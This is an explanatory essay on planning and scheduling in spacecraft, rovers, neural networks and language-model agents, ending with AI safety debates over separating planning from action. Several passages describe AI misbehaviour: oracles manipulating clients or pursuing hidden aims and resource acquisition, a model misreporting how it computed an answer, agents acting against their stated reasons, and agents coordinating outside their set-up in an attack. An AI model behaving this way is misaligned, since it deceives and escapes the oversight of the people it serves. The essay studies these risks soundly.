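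Soon after the experiment began on 17 May, telemetry showed that the planner was searching differently from its copy on the ground. This worried the team, because the conditions seemed practically identical. The plan turned out to be correct. The team later discovered that the spacecraft and the test system had different files of asteroid goals, so the two planners had been solving slightly different problems. Nayak and colleagues present this as evidence that the planner could handle last-minute changes to its goals. That is fair, but it also means that the operators hadn't realised the spacecraft was pursuing different goals from those in the test system.

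The most serious failure came the next morning, when the Remote Agent didn't turn off the ion engine as expected. Two processes in the Executive were each waiting for the other, which had never happened on the ground despite thousands of opportunities. The spacecraft was in no apparent danger, and the team stopped the experiment after collecting more information. They found the cause by late afternoon. The fault was in the code that executed the plan, so it is weak evidence about the risks of planning and scheduling together.

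The team designed and tested a six-hour scenario overnight to cover the missed objectives. The project's managers agreed to run it but refused to send a fix for the faulty code, because the team hadn't had time to test the fix enough. The new scenario ran on 21 May and met the remaining objectives. Goals were much easier to change than software, even in a system whose planner combined goals, actions and times.

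### Perseverance's onboard planner

Rover operators used to avoid most of these uncertainties by deciding the times themselves. They sent Perseverance a master sequence with fixed times for its activities, naps and heating, and allowed generous margins in case anything took longer than expected. On the earlier Curiosity rover, activities took on average 28% less time than predicted. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) describes the onboard planner that replaced this method on Perseverance on 5 October 2023. Operators now send a list of activities with their permitted start times, resource needs and dependencies, and the rover works out a schedule.

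Parjan and Gaines report early benefits that a fixed schedule would have struggled to match. One drive went 70 metres further than predicted and freed a Martian day, or sol, for other work. The rover also saved energy by sleeping when activities finished early, though it couldn't store about 20% of the savings because of limits on the battery's charge. These are the development team's own figures from the first few months.

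The onboard planner is mainly a scheduler, but it also decides what the rover does. It adds heating, chooses when the rover wakes and sleeps, and leaves out activities it can't fit in. JPL (2022) lists other design features, including optional activities, activities that can last longer if resources allow, and "switch groups", which let the planner choose between versions of an activity that use different amounts of resources. Operators still supply the activities and the limits, but they no longer decide exactly which activities the rover completes on a given sol, because that can depend on the temperature and the battery.

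*Enabling and Enhancing Astrophysical Observations with Autonomous Systems* (Amini, Chien and colleagues, 2019) describes the same change for spacecraft in general. Scientists want to make observations and engineers want to protect the craft, and both need its limited power and time. People on the ground have traditionally settled these conflicts while preparing the commands. With onboard planning, people state the goals and limits beforehand, and the software settles each conflict when it arises. This can make better use of the spacecraft, but it removes the occasion for scientists and engineers to discuss each conflict.

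The way an operator words a dependency can decide which activities the rover gives up when it runs late. In one test by Parjan and Gaines, four activities formed a chain, and the second ran so long that the third had no time to start. The planner dropped both the third and the fourth if the fourth required the third to have "finished", but dropped only the third if the requirement was "finished or not been scheduled".

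The rover's computer limits how well the planner can search. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) reports that a modern phone has about 50 times the computing power of the rover's computer, which the planner has to share with other critical software. To keep each run short, the planner places activities in order of priority and doesn't move an activity once it has placed it.

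This can cause the same problem as the arbitrary order in the toy-car factory. Suppose a high-priority test of the rover's arm could start at 10:00 or 12:00, while a lower-priority close-up image needs the arm at 10:00. If the planner places the test at 10:00, it can't place the image, although both would fit if the test started at 12:00. A program that combines the decisions may still make them one at a time instead of searching over them jointly.

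### Explaining why an activity is missing

A missing activity is harder to explain than a badly placed one. If the planner schedules an image while the rover is driving, an operator can see from the timetable which constraint someone forgot, but the timetable doesn't show why an image was left out. Agrawal and colleagues built Crosscheck to help operators on the ground with this problem. They use it with a scheduler that has the same core algorithm as the one on the rover.

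Crosscheck first looks for the point at which the missing activity stopped fitting. Suppose that activity is 40th in order of priority. Crosscheck reruns the scheduler with only the first 20 activities and the missing one. If the missing activity fits, a later activity causes the problem, so Crosscheck tries again with the first 30. If it doesn't fit, Crosscheck tries the first 10. It keeps halving the range, and five or six runs are enough to find the first activity that leaves no room.

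This method works if extra activities can only hinder others, but sometimes they help, for example by putting the rover into a state that another activity requires. Crosscheck therefore ignores such a requirement until the test includes all the higher-priority activities that might satisfy it. Shared heating could still disrupt the search in principle, since one activity can reduce the energy that a neighbouring activity needs.

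Crosscheck then works out which constraints conflict. It finds the times that satisfy each kind of constraint, then looks for any constraint that by itself rules out every time, then for pairs with no time in common, then groups of three, and so on. In an invented example, a half-hour image has to start between 10:00 and 12:00, follow a drive that ends at 11:30, and use the arm, which is busy from 11:30 to 13:00. Any two of these constraints leave some possible start time, but all three together leave none. The operator can solve the problem by letting the image start at 13:00, letting it happen before the drive, or moving the other use of the arm.

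In the worst case, the number of combinations doubles with each additional constraint. This hardly matters here, because Crosscheck considers only seven kinds of constraint at this stage, which gives at most 127 combinations. If any time satisfies all seven, Crosscheck then checks whether the problem was heating, energy, or the rover's sleep periods.

The explanation describes what stopped this particular scheduler. In the example of the arm test and close-up image, Crosscheck would report a conflict between the image's start time and the use of the arm. An operator might then allow the image to be taken later, even though scientists wanted it at 10:00. No constraint needed to be relaxed, because the scheduler could have met all of them by starting the test at noon. An operator who studied the timetable might notice this and restrict the test to noon, but the list of conflicting constraints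 doesn't show whether the request was impossible or the scheduler's search was too limited.

Explaining what happened on Mars is harder because the schedule keeps changing. Reich and Chien report that the planner runs between 5 and 55 times per sol, about 16 on average. A full account of every run would use up data capacity that the mission needs for other things, so the rover sends summaries of the schedule with the conditions at the start and end. Engineers on Earth then rerun the same scheduling code from those starting conditions to see each step.

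Such a reconstruction can be very precise, but only if the code and all its inputs are the same. The asteroid file on Deep Space One shows how easily one input can differ without anyone noticing. The reconstruction also comes only after the event. An activity may be absent from one schedule because the planner considers only part of the list at a time, and it may appear in the next. Operators who approve a list of activities in the morning are therefore approving a range of possible schedules, and they find out later which one the rover followed.

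### Routes from a language model

In December 2025, JPL let generative AI choose waypoints for the Perseverance rover, a job people had always done on earlier rover missions. Waypoints are fixed places where a rover takes up new instructions, usually no more than 100 metres apart. NASA reports that Anthropic's Claude models chose them for the drives on 8 and 10 December. The AI used orbital images and slope data to identify hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, then produced a continuous path. Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second.

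NASA calls Perseverance's drives the first on another world to be planned by AI. The AI planned the waypoints, but the rover's own software also made decisions about its path as it drove. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows a tool called Caspian, which the human planners use to see why the rover chose one path over others.

This arrangement separated the choice of route from its execution more clearly than the Remote Agent separated goals, actions and times. The AI produced waypoints that people could plot on a map. Before sending the drive commands, engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables. With this separate check, they could catch a bad route before it affected the rover.

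The check was mainly for compatibility with the rover's software, so a route could pass it and still be longer than necessary or miss an interesting rock. Two successful drives also can't show how often the AI would choose a poor route, or how its routes compare with those of experienced planners. Engineers can use Caspian to explain the rover's choices because the rover's software considers explicit paths that the tool can draw. A language model can produce a route without leaving rejected alternatives for engineers to examine.

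## Planning and scheduling inside learned systems

A system may have considered alternatives even if no rejected ones are visible. Programmers wrote the Deep Space One planner to keep its actions and times in explicit lists, but a trained neural network has no such lists. It computes its outputs through layers of numbers called activations, and training adjusts these calculations only to improve the results. If the network plans, researchers have to find the plan in the activations and then show that it affects what the network does.

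### A Sokoban network without a planner

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The general form of the game is PSPACE-complete, like the planning problems that Bylander studied.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that plays Sokoban on an 8×8 grid with four boxes and four targets. The network learned by trial and error over 250 million moves, without being given a model of what each move does or a procedure for searching ahead. It carries activations over from one move to the next and performs three rounds of computation before each move.

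The researchers say that an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence what it does. This is planning in the narrow sense, because the rewards used in training had already set the goal.

They first looked for signs of a plan. For each square, they defined two facts about the future: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each fact has five possible values, which are the four directions and "never". A linear probe, which is a very simple classifier, tries to read the value from the 32 activations that one layer of the network holds for that square. For each value *k*, it calculates a score

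*l<sub>k</sub>* = *w<sub>k</sub>* · *g*

where *g* is the list of activations and *w<sub>k</sub>* is a list of weights that the probe has learned. The value with the highest score is its prediction. A probe with only 160 weights can't work out much of a plan for itself, and probes that received the board instead of the activations did far worse. The network must therefore have computed most of the information.

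When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows tended to form connected routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, much like the two kinds of search in classical planning, and several could grow at once. In one example, a route turned out to be blocked and a longer one replaced it. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation, the routes matched the player's later moves more closely.

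A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the researchers also changed the activations. They designed 25 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route, and 25 in which a box could. Rotating and reflecting these levels gave them 200 of each type. The network normally takes the short route. To discourage this, they added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations for squares along that route. They also added the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted the intervention as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route.

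| Success rate (%) | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, trained probes | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Player's route, random probes | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, trained probes | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random probes | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The random probes show how often an arbitrary change of similar size has the same effect. Their results varied widely from probe to probe, so they are only a rough baseline, but the trained probes did better in every case.

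In the successful trials, the network still put every box on a target. Its plan changed but its goal did not, even though no component is dedicated to choosing between plans. This is some evidence that a person could alter one decision inside a learned system without disturbing the others. However, the intervention took a lot of work, because the researchers had to guess which facts the network might represent, design levels with exactly two routes, and suppress the short route again at every step.

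The evidence that the network has plans is stronger than the evidence that it evaluates them, which consists mainly of individual examples that look like evaluation. The experiment also can't test scheduling, because a single player makes one move at a time and all moves take the same time. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second type of network and a second game, but leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

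Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the mechanism behind planning-like behaviour in a Sokoban network trained without an explicit model of the game. The network stores future pushes in particular groups of activations. The connections between these groups encode how each push changes a box's position, so the network learned part of the game model itself. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a blocked route and erase its last few steps, allowing another route to replace it. These details make it harder to dismiss the behaviour as a set of rules of thumb that only resembles planning.

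### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but it could still benefit from planning ahead. For example, the second line of a rhyming couplet has to make sense and end with a particular sound, which is difficult for a writer who thinks about the rhyme only at the last word.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found features (patterns of activity that often correspond to recognisable concepts) for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected it to improvise the line and choose the rhyme at the end.

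They found these features with a more interpretable replacement model that only approximates the original, so they tested their explanation by intervening in Claude itself. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model changed the words in the middle of the line to suit "habit". They could also insert "green", a feature from another poem, but this affected the ending only if they did it at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended the line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. (The scoring may have been slightly generous, since one of the successes they print for "rabbit" ends in "hare".)

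The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Their method may have missed some, or the model may not always plan. They also say the method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples are successes. The experiments show that this model sometimes plans a line, but not how often.

A stored rhyme word is closer to a goal than to a plan, so *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for the later one. A model that has read "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", but it doesn't need that representation to write "is", so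 this would be forward planning only.

The simplest test uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue correctly, the model has to write "an" before "accountant". In the Qwen-3 family of open models, the 14-billion-parameter model correctly wrote "an" more than 80% of the time, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Switching off the features for the planned word made "an" less likely. Amplifying them fivefold greatly improved the results in sentences where models had failed to write "an".

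In the couplets, by contrast, the models seem to have settled the ending early without building the rest of the line around it. At the end of the first line, Hanna and Ameisen weakened the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for another. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for ordinary rhyming. But the words in between didn't prepare for the new rhyme. Under the same intervention, the models were just as likely to reach it from the middle of the original line as from the middle of the new one.

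In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) draw a much broader conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including some Qwen-3 models. They call implicit planning "a universal mechanism". They calculated the average difference in activations between lines with one rhyme and lines with another, then added it to the activations at the end of the first line. To test whether the second line led up to its new ending, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model complete what remained. The models produced the new rhyme about as often as they reproduced the original rhyme in lines written without the intervention.

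The studies disagree partly because their interventions differ. Hanna and Ameisen's rule for identifying rhyme features misses many of them, which could make their intervention too weak. The intervention by Maar and colleagues worked well in most of their models only on the last word of the first line. Changing the activations there might alter the word that the model attends to when generating a rhyme, without altering any stored plan.

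Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested for rhyme planning at the line break and at the last word separately. In the largest models from three families, probes at the line break could predict the coming rhyme. The researchers then replaced the activations with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. Doing this at the line break switched the rhyme in up to 63% of samples from Gemma-3-27B (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%), though that figure comes from only five pairs of prompts. In every other model they tested, it had almost no effect, and only replacing the activations at the last word worked. Most of the larger models therefore had information at the line break that they didn't use, so a successful probe isn't enough to show that a model has a plan.

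A language model could write a rhyming line by repeatedly attending to the word it must rhyme with and choosing each next word so that the line reaches a suitable ending. The line might read as if it were planned, but the model would have no stored plan to inspect or change. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) calls this improvisation and reports that Gemma-2-2B completes the rhyming task this way, without explicit signs of planning.

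The evidence for planning a word or two ahead is better than the evidence for planning whole lines, which varies with the model and the method. Maar and colleagues found that all 23 models changed "a" or "an" to suit a new answer when the researchers intervened at the end of a question, where there was no earlier rhyme to draw on. This agrees with the accountant test. Even a whole line is short, since the rhymes in Ma and Rui's couplets came about eight tokens after the line break. These experiments can't show whether a much larger model forms an internal plan for a task that takes hours.

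### The agent loop and the written plan

A language-model agent can work on a longer task because it writes things down and sees the results of its actions. Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, describes a loop with five steps. At time *t*, the agent receives an observation *o<sub>t</sub>* and retrieves relevant information *m<sub>t</sub>* from memory. The language model then proposes an action:

*a<sub>t</sub>* ~ π(· | *o<sub>t</sub>*, *m<sub>t</sub>*)

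Here π gives the probability of each action, and "~" means the model draws one of them. Other software checks that action, and a tool carries it out. The result goes into memory, and the loop starts again.

Suppose a company asks an agent to free 50 gigabytes on a server. The agent lists the largest folders, finds that old video files take up most of the space, checks whether anyone has opened them recently, and starts to compress them. It couldn't have planned the compression at the start because it didn't know the videos existed. When it issues the command to compress the first folder, the agent adopts a subgoal, chooses compression over deletion, and sets the start time for now. It may make all three decisions in one line of text, although a classical system could have stored them separately.

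*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes the language model from the runtime, the ordinary software that builds the prompts and runs the tools. The runtime determines which tools are available, what stays in memory, when to retry a failed action and when to stop. Engineers can read and change these rules. But the same model can be reliable with one runtime and unstable with another, because small changes to the format of its prompts or memory can alter its behaviour. A successful test therefore applies to the model and runtime together, and may not carry over if engineers replace part of the system.

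Many agents also write out a plan or explain their reasoning before they act. A reader can't tell from the text alone whether it determines the agent's later actions, so that a different text would lead to different actions, or merely accompanies actions that the model selects in some other way.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it had got this, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Its activations showed a different method, which combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. The explanation couldn't have caused the answer because it came afterwards, but a plan that comes before an action could cause that action.

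*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tests this by swapping an agent's reasoning. The agent has to decide whether to move log files, some of which are locked. The researchers prepared pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked at the start. With its own reasoning, an agent based on Qwen3-8B moved the file in 45 of 114 pairs when the file was unlocked and in none when it was locked. When the researchers gave the agent the locked history with the reasoning for the unlocked one, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs. An agent based on Qwen3.5-9B did the same in 41 of 104 pairs, the same number as when the file was unlocked.

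In these agents, the reasoning drove the action, even when the history contradicted it. This helps someone who reads the reasoning to predict what the agent will do next, but it also means the agent can't be relied on to notice when its reasoning is wrong or out of date. Both models are small and the task is artificial, so larger agents might check the history more carefully.

The reasoning can also fail to support the conclusion. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) reports that agents carry out the decisions they state but don't always draw the right conclusion from what they have written. An agent might list three reasons to keep a folder, conclude that it should delete the folder, and then delete it. This is compatible with the file experiment, where the action also followed the conclusion. A supervisor could predict the deletion from the conclusion but not from the reasons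 alone, which suggest that the agent will keep the folder.

Mismatches between agents' stated and actual decisions are hard to measure. The researchers identified decisions in two ways: a simple program took the last matching phrase in the text, or agents marked their decisions with an explicit tag. The mismatch rates from the two methods differed about tenfold. A high rate of apparent inconsistency may therefore come from how the researchers identified decisions in the text.

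These experiments concern the next action, but a ten-step plan has to influence the agent for much longer. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) describes a way to study this. An agent writes a plan before its second action, and the plan stays in the history. The researchers then replay the run without the plan and compare the model's activations at each step. The activations are practically identical before the plan appears.

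A difference after that point may not come from the plan's content, because removing the plan also shortens the history and shifts the position of everything after it. The agent may also have repeated parts of the plan in later messages, and those messages stay in the replay. The replay discards whatever the model would have written and continues with the original actions, so it measures a change in the activations but doesn't show whether the agent would have acted differently. A more direct test would be to rewrite the fifth step of a plan and check whether the fifth action changes.

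### Dividing work among agents

An agent can also lose its plan, since a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that receives a question, writes a research plan, and saves the plan to a separate memory, because the system cuts off the agent's working history beyond 200,000 tokens. The lead agent then creates subagents that search for different parts of the answer at the same time. When they report back, it decides whether to answer or start another round.

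The lead agent combines planning with scheduling because it decides both what the tasks are and how many agents will work on them. Unlike in the workshop example, the task durations aren't known in advance, and the results of one search can make another necessary or pointless.

Early versions sometimes created 50 subagents for a simple question. In another case, the lead agent gave a vague instruction to research the semiconductor shortage. One subagent researched the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

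The engineers responded by adding rules to the prompt. A simple factual question should get one agent and 3 to 10 tool uses, while a direct comparison might get two to four subagents with 10 to 15 uses each. Complex research might need more than ten subagents. These rules are part of the text the model reads, so it can misjudge a question or ignore them. Xu describes a firmer method, in which the system sets explicit limits on time, tokens, tool use and side effects. If the runtime enforces a limit of 15 searches, the model can't run a sixteenth, even if it rates that search as important. The rules in the prompt are more like weights in an objective function, because other considerations can outweigh them.

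Anthropic found that agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and systems with several agents about 15 times as many. But on the company's internal research test, a system with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents did 90.2% better than Claude Opus 4 alone.

The group could also use far more tokens, so this doesn't show that dividing the work is better in itself. Anthropic says such systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, the number of tokens alone accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. A fairer comparison would give a single agent the same number of tokens, although the agent might run out of room in its working history before using them all.

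Scheduling subagents is harder than dividing tokens among them. At the time of Anthropic's account, the lead agent had to wait for every subagent in a group to finish before it could continue. Suppose three searches take 4, 5 and 15 minutes, and the first result leads to another search that takes 10. If the lead agent waits for all three, the extra search starts at minute 15 and ends at minute 25. If it could start the extra search at minute 4, everything would finish by minute 15. Anthropic had considered letting the lead agent continue without waiting, but expected this to make combining results and handling errors harder.

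The company also wrote that the design was a poor fit for tasks with many dependencies between agents, including most coding tasks. The toy-car factory has a similar limit, because extra workers can't shorten the sequence of steps that all need the chassis.

Dividing work among agents also makes it harder to find out why a system reached a particular result. Agents given identical prompts can take different routes, and a small change to the lead agent can unpredictably change what the subagents do. Anthropic's engineers couldn't tell why agents had missed obvious information until they recorded each run in full.

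The subagents in Anthropic's design had no way to coordinate with one another, but design alone may not prevent coordination. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the agents in the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had coordinated outside their assigned set-up.

### Tests of action choice and timing

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) tests how well agents choose actions in tasks written in the planning language PDDL, so a program can verify that each action's preconditions hold and that the plan reaches its goal. Some of the tasks have no solution, and the agent should recognise this. In one version, the agent works through tools and has to distinguish actions that inspect the world from actions that change it. If it attempts an action whose preconditions don't hold, the test ends and counts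 as a safety violation.

The results give little evidence that prompting strategies or agent designs make language models competent planners. Asking the model to reason step by step or to write a plan before solving the task raised the success rate by up to 20 percentage points for three of the four models. For the fourth, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, no strategy did better than asking only for the answer. That model is old and lightweight, so its result is a poor guide to what the best current systems can do. But the differences among the four suggest that developers have to test whether a written plan helps each model.

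A model that always produces valid plans might still be a poor scheduler. In the workshop example, both orders for the vacuum chamber are valid, but one finishes four hours later. A test that checked only preconditions and goals would score them equally. A test of scheduling has to include durations, allow some tasks to overlap, and score plans on their finishing time or on whether they meet deadlines.

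Evaluating a schedule also requires checking the capacity of each resource. The workshop had only one vacuum chamber, so it couldn't both pack the spectrometer by hour 6 and finish loading by hour 9. A model that ignored this limit could put both instruments in the chamber at hour 0, pack the spectrometer by hour 5 and finish loading at hour 9. This impossible schedule would look better than any feasible one, while a model that correctly found that the deadlines conflict would produce no schedule.

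An agent can leave this arithmetic to other software. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* points out that a model can express a problem as code and have a reliable program execute it. An agent could therefore describe the workshop's tasks to an ordinary scheduler and let it calculate the times. The description would have to be accurate, though. If the agent left out the chamber's capacity, the scheduler would return the same impossible timetable, even if its calculations were correct.

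## The argument that separating planning from action makes AI safer

Some AI safety researchers propose using separate systems to make plans and to carry them out, so that people can examine a plan before it affects anything. An agent that hands its arithmetic to a scheduler also divides the work, but it does so because the scheduler does that part better.

### Tools, services and agencies

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised an early AI safety organisation, the Singularity Institute, for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. *Tools versus agents* quotes his definitions. Both use a data set *D* to calculate which action *A* would maximise some quantity *P*. An agent then carries out *A*, while a tool describes *A* to a person, along with its likely intermediate effects and other actions that would also give high values of *P*.

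His example of a tool was Google Maps. In the part of the critique that *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints, he writes that the software is far more intelligent than he is at planning routes, but has no "utility" to maximise. It displays a route, and the driver decides whether to take it. *Tools versus agents* gives a higher-stakes example, in which an AI system that has to prevent human suffering comes up with two plans: kill everyone, or cure all diseases and make people young and immortal. Someone who read both plans in a tool's report would reject the killing, while an agent would carry out whichever plan scored higher.

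Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, extends the idea from a single tool to an economy of AI services. Each service performs a task, such as translation or engineering design, and developing new services is itself a service. Drexler treats agents as one product among many and argues that progress doesn't depend on them.

In a later essay, Drexler describes an arrangement he calls an "open agency". Some models propose a variety of plans, and others criticise and compare them to help select one. Separate agents then carry out the plan in small steps, with schedules, budgets and accountability, while further systems monitor the results so that people can revise the plan. He recommends this for work such as building a factory or developing a drug, which needs several skills over a long period. He thinks a single agent may be efficient and harmless for tasks such as driving a car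 or playing a board game.

Drexler stresses that he is dividing roles, not competence. Extremely capable models could fill any or all of the roles. An open agency's safety therefore has to come from what each part receives, what it must hand over, and who can stop it, rather than from each part being too weak to do damage.

Researchers influenced by his work have divided agency into goals, awareness of the situation, planning, and the ability to carry out plans. People already divide these among themselves in different ways. A patient who follows a prescribed treatment at home relies on the doctor for the diagnosis and the plan but supplies the goal and the effort. The executor of a will takes the goal from the deceased and supplies the rest.

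The safety argument depends on four claims. The first is that separation reduces capability so little that developers will keep it. The second is that a system can make good plans without having aims of its own. The third is that whoever selects a plan can recognise harmful ones. The fourth is that limits on time and money contain whatever goes wrong when other systems or people carry out the plan.

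*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a partly fictionalised conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, contains a thought experiment that can test all of them. Someone asks an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, for a plan to cure cancer. Suppose the request comes from a medical charity, whose staff read the plan and carry it out.

### What separation costs

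Waiting for approval takes time. A program that trades shares within milliseconds would be useless if a person had to approve each trade. In other work the delay is tolerable, but customers in a hurry will prefer a firm whose system acts overnight to one whose system waits until morning for a signature. Developers can therefore come under pressure to turn their tools into agents, even if they think tools are safer.

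The charity could spend a week reading a plan whose clinical trials will take years. Reviewing every later decision would be much harder. Suppose the plan leads to 200 laboratory experiments, each of which takes a day and depends on the previous result. A day's review before each experiment would double the programme from 200 days to 400. A review before every tenth experiment would add only 20 days, but some system would then choose nine experiments out of ten without approval, so the charity would be using an agent for most of the work.

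Separation can also lose information. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* points out that a language model can influence the runtime only through text or code that the runtime can interpret. If the model is unsure whether an action will work, its uncertainty affects what the runtime does only if engineers have provided a way to express it. In an animal's brain, such signals are continuously available to the circuits that select actions. The paper suggests that "integrated agents", which learn memory, action choice and recovery from errors as a single system, might cope better with disturbances. They are still hard to build, partly because collecting training data from realistic environments is expensive, and are much less widely used than agents with a separate runtime. So far, this loss of information doesn't seem to have made separation uncompetitive.

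The safety benefit of this separation may disappear. Developers increasingly train agents on the results of whole tasks, so the model learns which tool to use, when to stop and how to recover from a mistake, rather than relying on the runtime's rules. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* predicts that control will keep moving into the model unless someone deliberately counteracts this. The boundary between model and runtime would remain, but fewer important decisions would cross it.

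Drexler argues that competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI systems, and that effective oversight adds value to design work instead of obstructing it. This is plausible for decisions that are few and large. The charity wants to decide for itself which cancers to work on, and doing so takes little time compared with the research. The argument is much weaker for the small decisions in between, where asking a person takes a lot of time relative to the stakes of any one decision. Together, those decisions can still change the strategy. If a system chooses 180 of the 200 experiments, it may largely determine which treatments the charity ends up testing.

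### Planners with no aims of their own

A planner can work like a function that takes a situation and a goal and returns a plan. The goal is an input, so someone can replace it with a different one, or its opposite, and nothing in the planner would act to prevent the change. People can plan this way too. A householder who wants better locks can work out how a burglar would get in without wanting to steal anything.

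It is hard to know whether a particular planner works like this. Developers might be unable to train a powerful general planner without giving it some aim of its own, or they might insert one deliberately. The oracle could then give the charity a plan that would cure cancer but also, for example, make every hospital dependent on software from the oracle's developer. A bias is less worrying than an aim. An adviser who never suggests anything illegal will miss some options, but the omissions don't all push the client towards one outcome.

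Drexler described large language models as generators of varied outputs, most of which people discard, rather than as agents that seek goals. He acknowledged that these models can simulate characters who behave as agents, and that some of those characters had threatened people. His description fits a model trained only to predict text, but it fits less well when developers have also trained the model to get results over many steps, as they now often do.

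A planner can distort its advice even without a long-term aim if its training rewards the wrong thing. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists several problems with oracles. For example, they might manipulate users into asking easy but useless questions. They might also favour changes that make the world simpler or easier to control, because that would make questions about it easier to answer.

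Drexler proposes a way to remove one of these incentives. He accepts that an adviser optimised for results has a reason to manipulate its client's decision, but claims that this isn't true of an adviser optimised for results conditional on the client's action. The difference is easy to see in symbols. Let *m* be the adviser's message, Pr(*a* | *m*) the probability that the client responds with action *a*, and *V*(*a*) the expected value of that action. Optimising for results means choosing the message that maximises

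Σ<sub>*a*</sub> Pr(*a* | *m*) × *V*(*a*)

An adviser can raise this sum by changing the client's mind, with good arguments or tricks. If it only has to estimate *V*(*a*) for each possible action, the probabilities no longer matter, and it gains nothing from influencing the client's choice.

Suppose the charity is choosing between a vaccine worth 60 points and a drug worth 50. An accurate report would leave the staff equally likely to choose either, for an average of 55 points. If the report exaggerated the drug's side effects, they would choose the vaccine 90% of the time, for an average of 59. An adviser optimised for results would therefore exaggerate, while one that had to estimate each value accurately would not, because exaggerating would make its estimate for the drug less accurate.

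This works only if someone can judge the estimates fairly. The charity will never find out what the option it rejected would have achieved. If trainers score only the estimates for actions that clients go on to take, an adviser could score better by steering clients towards actions with predictable results, so it would still have an incentive to manipulate them. Drexler also concedes that competition may favour systems that produce "perversely appealing messages". For example, a charity that compares two oracles may buy the one whose plans are more enjoyable to read.

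### Whether the danger is in the search

Wentworth's argument doesn't depend on the planner's motives. He imagines a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work, with no agent involved and no plan yet chosen. Most of the plans wouldn't work. Most of the ones that would work involve acquiring resources, for the reasons Omohundro gave, and most ways of acquiring resources are bad for people. Requiring that a plan cure cancer doesn't exclude these harmful plans. Excluding them would take a description of what people value, which is far longer and more complicated than the goal.

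Suppose that a harmless plan has to meet 30 independent conditions, and that a plan selected only because it works has an even chance of meeting each. About one working plan in a billion would then be harmless. In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Wentworth says that people tend to imagine asking an oracle for 100 plans and finding about half of them reasonable. He thinks they would have to read a great many to find a good one, and would have to be able to recognise it.

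There is good reason to doubt that harmless plans would be as rare as in the calculation, because real oracles don't pick at random from all possible plans. An oracle that has learned from human writing would start with the sort of plan a medical researcher might propose, and most researchers don't propose taking over hospitals. However, this starting point provides less protection the further the search has to go beyond ordinary proposals, and the charity wouldn't need the oracle if ordinary proposals could cure cancer.

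Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher whose view the dialogue aims to explain, thinks the danger lies in the work itself, not in who or what does it. He gives the example of an oracle that designs a DNA sequence for a laboratory to make. He sees no obvious difference in safety between the oracle sending the sequence directly and a person reading and retyping it. He accepts that a planner that considered only hypothetical situations would be somewhat less dangerous than an agent. But anyone could describe the real world to it as a hypothetical situation and connect its output to tools, and neither step would take much programming.

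Karnofsky's definitions partly support this argument. A tool and an agent begin with the same calculation, so both will find a harmful action if it scores best. But the tool reports the action instead of taking it, so a person can reject it. Separating planning from action therefore adds some safety, as long as that person can see the harm.

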